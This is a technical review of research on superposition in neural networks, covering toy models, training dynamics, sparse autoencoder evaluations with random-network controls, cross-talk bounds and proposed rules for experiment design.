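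The KL divergence penalizes adding a false token much less than missing a true one. Suppose five tokens are present and each should have a probability of 0.2. If the network adds one false token and gives all six equal probability, the divergence is log(6/5), or 0.18. If it gives one of the true tokens a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally among the other four, the divergence is about 2.3. A network that ignored half the vocabulary would therefore have a much higher loss than one that occasionally added a false token.

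Overlap between the hashes of the tokens present can even help, because those tokens then mark fewer positions, which makes a false match less likely. Across the whole vocabulary, though, the hashes need to differ.

Gibson's explanation of the network is incomplete, and the post says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. But the experiment shows that a sparse binary code can arise from training with a commonly used loss on a task other than copying. The experimenter still decided that all the tokens present must receive equal probability, so the loss is high when the network misses any of them.

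### Which losses do practical networks use?

Few practical networks minimise fourth-power error. Squared error is common when the target is a list of numbers, as in image generators that learn to predict noise. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount the network can't change. Gibson's loss is therefore the closer comparison at the output of a language model.

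For small errors, cross-entropy also acts as a squared error with very unequal weights on different tokens. If the predicted distribution is correct and the pre-softmax score of a token with probability r changes by a small amount δ, the expected loss rises by about r(1 − r)δ²/2. The same change raises the expected loss about 160,000 times more for a token with a probability of 0.2 than for one with a probability of one in a million. A linear network can gain from overlapping directions when errors on inactive outputs count less than errors on active ones, so cross-entropy can favour superposition at the output without a higher exponent.

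This argument applies to tokens, whose scores appear directly in the loss. A feature in a middle layer has no target or loss of its own. How much an error in it matters depends on the later layers, which may filter out a small error, amplify it or combine it with others. These one-layer experiments therefore can't show whether squared error, a higher power or something closer to cross-entropy best describes the error's effect.

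## Which findings depend on how the network is trained?

Changing the exponent in the loss changes which arrangement of features is best, but training doesn't always find the best arrangement. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, so it can stop at a local minimum, where every small step would raise the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

The linear comparison model largely avoids this problem. As Chen and colleagues explain, it has one best solution, apart from rotations, and at every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss decreases in some direction. Adding a ReLU removes this guarantee.

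### What selecting runs can hide

For each point of their phase diagram, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, dropped the one with the highest loss, and averaged the other nine. If one run in ten failed to find the best arrangement, about three-quarters of the points would show no sign of failure, because at most one of their ten networks would have failed. At the other points, the average would mix different arrangements. McGrath explained a blurry patch in the diagram by a smooth change in the best weights, but averaging runs that ended in different minima would also cause blur.

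For the networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, the team selected among runs much more heavily, showing the best of 1,000. A solution that only 0.3% of runs reach has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs. The team did this because these small networks were hard to optimise, and it showed that the best weights kept the same configuration over whole ranges of sparsity.

The pentagon experiments also required choosing among training runs. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to optimise than those with three, so they fitted each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. They also plotted the loss of every run, including the worse solutions, which let them follow the pentagon and the two antipodal pairs separately and see where their losses crossed.

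Two-dimensional hidden layers may exaggerate how much the results depend on training. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports that a related toy model was much less sensitive to the random seed and training settings when it had more than three hidden dimensions.

### Stuck at a pentagon

Chen and colleagues compared the best solution with the one training reaches in a network with six features and two hidden dimensions, where exactly one feature is active at a time. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, but they never saw gradient descent move from a pentagon to a hexagon.

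They trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, starting near a square arrangement of four features so that the network would pass through several arrangements with high loss. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the levels matched the critical points they had calculated. One route led from the square to a pentagon, and then to a pentagon with a positive bias on the sixth output, equal to the sixth feature's average value of 1/12.

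| Arrangement | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output always 0 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, sixth output always 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Training can get stuck at the second arrangement because a small first step towards storing the sixth feature raises the loss. If the pentagon stays fixed and the sixth feature gets a direction of small length a, the network reproduces that feature slightly better, which lowers the loss by about 0.10a². But the other five features now affect the sixth output, which raises the loss by about 0.19a². Chen and colleagues note that the change may still occur, but with a low probability at each step.

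The learning coefficient in the table measures how precisely an arrangement fixes the weights. In the first arrangement, the sixth feature's two coordinates and its bias can vary within limits without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes all three, and each adds 1/2 to the coefficient. Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, favours a low coefficient when there are few examples and a low loss when there are many. The theory predicts a change from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues found it between 600 and 700 when they sampled from the Bayesian distribution. Their gradient descent runs used 1,000 examples, enough for Bayesian inference to favour the hexagon, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why training didn't move to it.

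These runs show that training can pass through, or stop at, a regular shape that isn't the best available. Because they began from specially chosen weights, they don't show how often random starting weights lead to a hexagon.

### Jumps during training

The plateaus in this small model may explain the jumps that Elhage and colleagues saw in a much larger one. They followed the training of a network in which every feature ended in an antipodal pair. Some features swapped places as they jumped. The loss fell very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many such jumps. Chen and colleagues' theory supports this idea only for models with two hidden dimensions and inputs with one active feature.

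The path a network takes during training can vary more between runs than the solution it reaches. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three hidden dimensions on two sets of three correlated features. The network first learned a linear solution similar to principal component analysis, then rearranged the features in distinct stages. Runs differed in the middle of training, but the final arrangement, an octahedron with features from different sets opposite each other, seemed to attract them strongly.

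Later theory doesn't always include this rearrangement. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies how quickly a network learns when its features overlap, but it fixes the feature directions at random and trains only the weights that process the compressed vector. It therefore can't explain how training arranges the directions.

### Sharing a neuron by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that features can come to share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

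*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the work, describes the model. It's a tied network like the standard one, with a ReLU on the output but no biases, and m is at least n. Each training input contains exactly one active feature, with the value 1. The loss also includes a penalty on the absolute size of the hidden activations:

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

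Here ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms are the usual loss for one active feature.

At the start, random weights spread each feature over all the neurons. Reconstruction makes each of a feature's weights grow in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As weights disappear, this threshold rises until usually only one weight is left. The neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature is the most likely to keep that feature.

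Two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are about n²/2m such collisions on average. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. In the other half, the signs are opposite and the ReLU removes the negative interference, so training does not separate the features and the neuron continues to represent both. The predicted number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/4m.

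The researchers tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. The measured numbers followed the predicted trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. With four polysemantic neurons at the largest width, more than 3,800 of the 4,096 neurons would be unused, so a lack of neurons can't explain why features share them.

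The shared neurons contain the same antipodal pairs as the standard model. The directions in each pair overlap and the decoder recovers both features, so the pair meets the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt, even though the layer has more dimensions than features. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition, such as perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons. Incidental polysemanticity differs from these because it produces overlap, but without pressure on capacity.

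The standard setup can't test this alternative because it always has fewer dimensions than features, so a test would have to vary the width. If lack of space causes the overlap, it should disappear once the layer has as many neurons as features. Incidental sharing decreases only gradually as the layer widens, and with 256 features the formula still predicts one shared neuron at a width of 16,384. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

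A reader objected that the experiment assumes features never occur together, so sharing a neuron causes no errors. The reader predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features were often active together and training lasted long enough. One of the researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

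The penalty could preserve some pairs even if their features did occur together. Suppose two features already share a neuron, and one of them gains a small weight δ on an unused neuron. The benefit is proportional to δ², because the tied network uses the weight once to write the feature and once to read it. The penalty is proportional to δ, so it exceeds the benefit when δ is small enough. Occurring together might still keep two features from forming such a pair earlier in training, when each feature is spread over many neurons.

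Without the penalty, rotating the hidden layer would leave the loss unchanged, so asking which neuron holds a feature would mean little. The researchers acknowledge that such penalties are uncommon in modern networks. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect, so the mechanism doesn't depend on this particular penalty.

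Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) give further evidence that the loss doesn't determine how many features a neuron represents. They changed which local minimum training found, which made their toy models more monosemantic (more neurons responded to a single feature) without increasing the loss. So in their models, one can't infer from a polysemantic neuron that sharing it between features improved performance.

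### Storing examples instead of features

Elhage and colleagues trained their network on an unlimited supply of new synthetic examples. Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of examples and found that, when the set was small, the network stored the examples instead of the features.

The experiments used 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so an example had ten active features on average. Every example was rescaled to length 1 to make memorising easier. Training took 50,000 updates, each using the whole dataset, with a learning rate that rose briefly and then fell to zero. Training also included weight decay, which strengthened the word clusters in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

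With a small training set, the feature directions looked disorderly, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. Applying the formula for feature dimensionality to these vectors gave each example about 2/T of a dimension, an equal share of the two hidden dimensions.

This makes sense because the examples behave like very sparse features. Only about 1% of pairs of examples share an active feature, and the network receives one example at a time. Memorising is therefore a good solution to the training problem, so gradient descent hasn't failed. With few examples, the training loss doesn't reward the network for learning features that also occur in new data.

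With a large training set, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. With a medium-sized training set, the arrangement was hard to interpret. The loss on new examples rose and then fell as the training set grew, a pattern known as double descent.

Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
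|---|---|---|
| Intermediate regime begins | About 700 examples | About 100 |
| Network learns features | About 5,000 examples | About 20,000 |
| Loss on new examples in between | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

Every example has a squared length of 1, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. In the intermediate regime, both versions had losses above 1. As far as Jermyn could tell, the two sets of experiments used the same settings, and the original team could not explain the difference either. The three regimes are therefore better established than their boundaries. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent with a tenth as many features, other loss functions and a ReLU on the hidden layer.

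Jermyn then tested what determines when the network starts to learn features. Changing the features' frequency moved this transition, but changing the weight decay did not. The networks learned features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, though this rule worked less well with more hidden dimensions.

Repeating examples in the training set can make the network store those examples instead of features. When one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the network stored it in place of one of its five features. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them instead of the features. The length of training can also matter, because some networks trained on 10,000 examples briefly learned features and then lost them.

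This experiment also involved a lot of selection. Olah had predicted the effect, but Henighan had to tune the training settings carefully to produce it, and in some experiments the team kept only the run with the lowest training loss. The gain from learning features was tiny, since storing five of 10,000 equally common features removes only about 0.05% of the error. The experiment shows that the standard network can store something other than the experimenter's features, but not how often larger networks do so.

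Researchers know what a network's training examples are, which isn't true of its features. Olah used this to look for memorised examples in a network with 512 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. A few examples had almost 100 times the typical dimensionality, and they tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah thought the network might have memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

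### Shapes that only some runs reach

The clearest figures for how often training reaches the arrangements that researchers analyse come from studies of recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state between steps. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained these networks to output each input after a delay of τ steps. A network that remembers n features throughout the delay must track n(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age, often in only two dimensions.

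In a linear recurrent network, each step applies the same matrix to the hidden state, so a feature's direction changes with each step. If the readout has a ReLU, a feature causes no false output while its direction points away from the readout direction. A good solution therefore keeps each feature pointing away until its output is due, then turns it towards the readout direction. The trained networks approximated this with feature directions that moved in a spiral.

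The best networks stored five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with longer delays. With no delay, the task is ordinary copying, and the five features formed the familiar pentagon.

According to Shi and colleagues, only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks showed the geometries that Sharma and colleagues analysed, depending on the settings. Sharma and colleagues' analysis may therefore describe the best solutions correctly but poorly predict which arrangement a single network will learn. Shi and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know how common or stable these geometries are in wider networks.

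## Do tests on trained networks escape the toy model's assumptions?

To find out whether superposition occurs outside toy models, researchers have to study networks whose features nobody chose. Most researchers use sparse autoencoders, in which each unit, called a latent, has one learned direction and only a few latents are active on any input.

Sparse autoencoders build in much of what the toy model assumes. They treat activations as sums of directions, give each feature a single direction and make features rare. Researchers also choose the number of latents, usually many times the number of dimensions in the layer. An autoencoder with 16,000 latents returns 16,000 directions whether or not the network stores that many features. Finding them is therefore weak evidence for superposition unless the same procedure fails on a matched control, such as an untrained network.

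### Counting features with an autoencoder

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to make the count depend on the network and not just on the number of latents. They calculate the share sᵢ of the autoencoder's total activity that comes from latent i, and define the number of effective features as

exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ log sᵢ)

This equals 10 if ten latents share the activity equally, and is less if a few dominate. If it exceeds the number of neurons, they count the layer as in superposition.

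The measure doesn't always find superposition. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more effective features than neurons, probably because the inputs to these tasks aren't sparse. The results also contradicted the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability to adversarial examples. If it did, training a network to resist them should reduce the number of effective features, but in some networks the number rose.

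A positive result is harder to interpret. Suppose a layer of m neurons stores m perpendicular features that take both positive and negative values. Latents can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two for each feature, pointing in opposite directions. The layer could then score 2m effective features without any superposition. Bereska and colleagues also tied the autoencoder's weights, as in the standard toy model. They validated the measure on toy models, where it had a correlation of 0.94. This shows that the measure works if a network's features have the form the toy model assumes.

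### What each design can find

Autoencoders also differ in their assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derived these assumptions in *Projecting Assumptions* from the region of activation space in which a latent can respond. A latent can pick out a single concept only if the concept fits the shape of that region.

| Design | How it keeps latents sparse | What it assumes about concepts |
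|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Sets values below a learned threshold to zero | The same |
| TopK | Keeps only the k largest values | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

They then trained autoencoders on data that broke the assumptions. In one test, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane, and no straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the others. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. In another test, each of five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupied.

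Only one concept was present at a time, so these experiments don't test superposition. But they show that an autoencoder's failure to find a concept is poor evidence that the network lacks it. Agreement between ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders also adds little evidence, because both make the same assumption.

### Autoencoders with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on synthetic data that matched the toy account exactly. They placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

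When all features were equally frequent, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features; one recovered only 3. The fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mostly the most frequent ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions, even when the activations do contain features in superposition.

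The team then trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. A "frozen decoder" keeps every direction at its random starting value. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. A "frozen encoder" makes each latent respond to a fixed, random direction.

The restricted versions came close to fully trained autoencoders on three common evaluations. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, on predicting from a verbal description when a latent is active. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a fact in the model without disturbing others. The editing result is the most surprising. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale and require an intervention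 of this kind for claims near the top.

However, the soft-frozen decoder, which gave the closest match on editing, can still learn a good deal about the features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, even the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

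The fully frozen versions did worse. With 160 active latents, a trained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79%, and the two frozen versions 58% and 60%. On editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.72–0.74. Detecting a concept from one latent was the weakest test, since the frozen decoder and the trained autoencoder both scored 0.70 at one setting. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

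Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of autoencoders in general. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that a network's features lie along the directions an autoencoder has found.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Another control randomises the network but not the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For some copies, they drew weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A language model then described what activated each latent and used the description to predict where the latent would be active.

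The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but random networks scored lower in the smallest. A further control gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers as input, so the network couldn't recognise the word, and scores fell almost to chance.

Random networks can score well because text is sparse. If an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, h = Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ, multiplying it by a random matrix R gives Σᵢ xᵢ(RWᵢ), which changes the directions but leaves the feature values as sparse as before. Random networks may also create apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, autoencoders could describe the output about as sparsely as when the input was built from sparse features.

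An untrained language model can meet the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt. It assigns a random direction to each of its tokens, which far outnumber its dimensions. Only one token occurs at each position, so a suitable decoder can identify it even though the directions overlap. Superposition of tokens at the input therefore doesn't show what training favours.

The trained and random networks did differ on one measure, the range of tokens that latents responded to. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract features. In random networks, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

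Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a sharper contrast by testing whether different autoencoders learn the same directions. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and its own random starting weights. They counted a direction as reappearing in another autoencoder if one of that autoencoder's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. When they repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few directions reappeared consistently, although verbal descriptions of the autoencoders' latents could still score highly.

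This test could have counted against the toy account, because a trained network might have had no more stable directions than a random one. Instead, it had about 8,500, many more than the layer has dimensions, even if some form opposite pairs. This result is some of the best evidence that trained activations contain a large set of overlapping directions that random weights don't produce.

But stable directions may be combinations of features, like the "red square" directions in the experiment with coloured shapes, rather than the features the network uses. All 96 autoencoders had the same design and were trained on the same activations in the same order, so they may share a bias towards such combinations.

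Features can also exist even when different autoencoders learn different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a direction learned for one of those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other autoencoders. The autoencoders found the same plane but learned different directions within it. Toy models with two hidden dimensions also fit their features into a plane, so autoencoders may be least reliable where superposition is densest.

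### The least possible cross-talk

Other researchers look for signs of learning in how well a set of directions limits interference. When n features share m dimensions, a linear readout can't remove all of it. Borobia and colleagues use the term cross-talk for the interference that remains after each readout has been scaled to return its own feature at full strength. The mean squared cross-talk between two features is at least

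(n − m)/(m(n − 1))

This follows from the n × n table that shows how strongly each feature affects each readout. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n. Because the table also has rank at most m, the squares of all its entries must add up to at least n²/m. The diagonal contributes n to this total, so the squares of the other n(n − 1) entries, which represent cross-talk, must add up to at least n²/m − n. The regular pentagon (n = 5, m = 2) meets this minimum exactly, with a mean squared cross-talk of 0.375.

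Random directions also reach the floor, so a value close to it doesn't show that training has found an efficient arrangement. The lowest cross-talk a linear readout can achieve depends on the features' leverage scores, which add up to m. If feature i has leverage hᵢ, its squared cross-talk adds up to at least 1/hᵢ − 1. Summed over all features, this bound is smallest when every feature has the same leverage, m/n. No feature stands out in a large set of random directions, so their leverages are nearly equal. In seven random sets, Borobia and colleagues measured cross-talk between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor.

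Even a useless arrangement can reach the floor. The earlier example of 100 features in two perpendicular groups of identical directions reaches it because all its leverages are equal.

The team then measured 40 released dictionaries, which are lists of directions taken from trained models. Sparse autoencoders supplied 24 of them, and the other 16 were weight matrices from inside a small language model. All 40 had more cross-talk than random sets of the same shape, at 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the floor. For comparison, the ratio would be 1.044 if n = 16m and half the features had leverages 20% above average and the other half 20% below. The layer mattered more than the number of latents. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer. In Pythia-160m, it stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the number of latents grew sixteenfold.

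Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features must be active together before there is some feature that no threshold on a linear readout can detect on every input. The released dictionaries reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random sets did.

Training an autoencoder might make leverages uneven regardless of what the network has learned. To check, the team compared released autoencoders for ten layers of SmolLM2-135M with autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy. The ratios for the random copy were between 1.0038 and 1.0065, close to the floor, while those for the trained model were at least 1.0105 in all ten layers. Most of the unevenness therefore comes from what the model learned, though the random copy's ratios were slightly above those of purely random directions.

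This comparison could have failed, but it doesn't test whether superposition exists. The regular polygons might suggest that training spreads a language model's features as evenly as possible, and the result counts against that idea. Toy networks also spread features unevenly when the features differ in frequency or importance, so the result is compatible with superposition among unequal features.

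### Four hundred small networks

Released models can't show which training choice produced their geometry. Borobia and colleagues therefore trained 400 small networks on a sparse task, varying the loss, the width, the number of features and the sparsity. For each network they calculated a frontier κ. A threshold on a linear readout can detect every feature on every input with fewer than κ active features. With n = 2m, the frontiers were:

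| Width m | Squared error | Fourth-power error | Untrained random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

Networks trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum cross-talk. Some of their feature directions were very short, which fits Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's finding that squared error leads such networks to ignore half the features. Networks trained with fourth-power error stayed within 0.1% of the minimum, but untrained directions came within 2% of it, so the frontier is a better sign of learning than the distance from the minimum.

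Before training the widest networks, the team recorded a prediction of 10.79 for the frontier under fourth-power error. They measured 10.510, 2.6% lower. They call this a weak test because the prediction came from a two-parameter curve fitted to only three widths. The result shows that the frontier grows regularly in these networks, but it doesn't show anything about language models.

The advantage over untrained directions also stopped growing, rising from 1.3 active features at m = 50 to 1.8 at m = 200, then falling to 1.6 at m = 400. All the networks trained for 50,000 steps, so the widest may not have trained for long enough. Doubling the number of features lowered the frontier, from 6.02 to 4.31 at m = 100.

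The task itself didn't reward low cross-talk. When the team kept random feature directions fixed and trained only the readout, the trained readout had about 1.9 times the lowest possible cross-talk. Yet at m = 100, the readout with the least cross-talk had 4.7 times the training loss of the trained one.

The team lists several limits:

- The frontier describes the worst combination of features, which may rarely occur.
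- The comparison with a randomly initialised model rests on a single pair of models, and the 400 networks on one family of tasks.
- An autoencoder's unused latents affect its cross-talk score even though they don't affect its output.
- Nobody has shown that higher cross-talk makes a dictionary less useful in practice.

They also withdrew some of their own claims. They had chosen a decision threshold incorrectly, which made it seem that a linear probe reading activations before the ReLU could recover inputs with one more active feature than the network could. After the correction, the network's own readout could recover inputs with two more active features than a fitted linear probe could at m = 400. This doesn't show that nonlinear decoding is better, because the probe could have represented the same readout, but the fitting procedure failed to find it.

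### Predicting the loss of language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* tests the toy account without an autoencoder by predicting how a language model's loss depends on its width. In its toy model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means a few features dominate.

As in the networks of Guo and colleagues, when the network stores only some features, most of the loss comes from the ones it drops, and when it stores them all, most comes from interference. If it stores about m features and α is above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), so the rate depends strongly on the data. If it stores every feature, the loss falls as 1/m, as do the squared overlaps between directions. When a few features dominate, rare features with large overlaps change the rate. In the trained toy networks, the loss fell roughly as 1/m raised to the power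 of 1 or 2(α − 1), whichever is larger, so the 1/m rule holds up to an α of about 1.5.

The researchers used weight decay to set the amount of superposition. Positive weight decay made the network drop rare features, while negative weight decay pushed every feature direction towards length 1, so the network stored all the features. These experiments show how the loss behaves once a network is in superposition, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce superposition.

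To apply the theory to language models, they treated tokens as features that overlap in the output head, the matrix that turns the last hidden layer into a score for each token. Token frequencies in text have an α close to 1. For that α, the theory predicts that the loss would hardly fall with width, giving an exponent near 0, if the models stored only the most frequent tokens, and that the exponent would be 1 if they stored all tokens. The fitted exponent mentioned earlier, 0.91 ± 0.04, comes from four families of open models. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

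This prediction could have failed, and the data clearly favour an exponent near 1 over one near 0. But neither range includes 1, and the fit has a separate constant for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width. Wider models also usually have more layers, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how depth affects the loss. They assume that its contribution falls at a similar rate. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts 1/m because many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, although they think this theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need.

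Choosing to test tokens in the output head also settles part of the question in advance. A language model has more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so its token directions must overlap unless most of them have length zero. The researchers found that the mean squared overlap in real output heads is roughly proportional to 1/m, as predicted. Random directions have the same average overlap, so this measurement can't show that training arranged the tokens. The test also doesn't count the features in the middle layers, where no vocabulary fixes their number.

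## What experiments would supply less of the answer in advance?

Most of the earlier experiments settle part of the answer in advance, as the output-head test does. Their weaknesses suggest nine rules for designing better experiments.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Take feature statistics from data | Feature values and correlations change both when features share a dimension and which ones share it |
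| Use a task other than copying | Copying penalises the loss of every listed feature, whether or not anything would use it |
| Assign no importance weights | In a real network, importance depends on later layers that are training at the same time |
| Leave the readout untied | Tying makes interference symmetric and helps to fix the geometry |
| Vary the loss | The same network drops half its features under squared error and none under fourth-power error |
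| Include a width at which superposition is unnecessary | Features can share neurons by accident when there are neurons to spare |
| Add matched controls | Random directions and untrained networks reproduce several supposed signs of learning |
| Register predictions first | Choosing the best of 1,000 runs, or tuning settings until a pattern appears, hides how typical the result is |
| Let rival explanations win | Polysemantic neurons and circles of months each fit several explanations |

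The rule about registering predictions is easy to follow. Borobia and colleagues recorded their forecast for the widest networks before training them. They also released all 400 networks and a list of nine defects they had found in their own work, with the claims each defect invalidated.

### Synthetic features with more realistic statistics

Several research groups already follow some of these rules. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a large synthetic dataset for testing sparse autoencoders, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active per input. As with words, a few features are common and most are rare, with probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005. Weak random correlations link the features, and 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. In a tree, a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active, and features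 with the same parent are never active together.

The researchers trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on this data. The best design detected features with an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, which learn from the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear classifier could find nearly all of the information about when these features were present.

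Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. A design called matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered features badly. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse. It had learned to use the overlap to reconstruct activations without finding the features. Korznikov and colleagues tested other designs on the same data, and one explained 80% of the variance even though the average cosine between a true direction and the closest learned one was only 0.32.

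Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders are at fault, because every feature in the dataset is a direction. That is convincing for this dataset, but in a language model either the autoencoder or the assumption that features are directions could be wrong. They also gave the autoencoders only a quarter as many latents as there are features, which encourages latents to mix features. They justify this by saying that language models have more features than any autoencoder has latents, which is itself a form of the superposition hypothesis. They set the amount of overlap to their estimate of what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features that model has.

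The researchers drew the feature directions in this dataset at random and then pushed them slightly apart, so no network learned them. The benchmark can therefore test methods for finding superposition, but it can't show whether training produces it.

The dataset is still useful for checking the evaluations themselves, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does. Its negative controls include autoencoders with random weights and one whose directions are in the wrong order. Its positive control is a perfect autoencoder, built from the first 4,096 true directions, that returns the exact feature values. If an evaluation can't distinguish the perfect autoencoder from the random ones, it isn't measuring feature recovery.

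### Overlap that the autoencoder creates

*Sparse but Wrong*, by the same two researchers, follows the rule about including a width at which superposition is unnecessary. Its smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so two are active at once on average, and the first tends to occur with each of the others.

An autoencoder learned all five directions when it was allowed an average of two active latents per input. The researchers then lowered this limit to 1.8 and started training from the correct directions. The latents for the other four features moved towards the first feature. When the correlations were negative, these latents moved away from it.

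A larger version has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. With a limit of five active latents, the squared error was 2.73 for the learned directions and 4.88 for the true ones. The researchers prove that when the limit is too low, the true directions are not even a local minimum, so training moves away from them. Raising the limit from 2 to 11 during training did not fully correct the learned directions, but lowering it from 20 to 11 did no harm.

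The data contained no superposition, yet the autoencoder returned overlapping directions because the features were correlated and the limit was wrong. The researchers think most autoencoders in use have too low a limit. So a test that infers superposition in a language model from overlapping directions needs a control with correlated features stored at right angles.

### Networks with a known program

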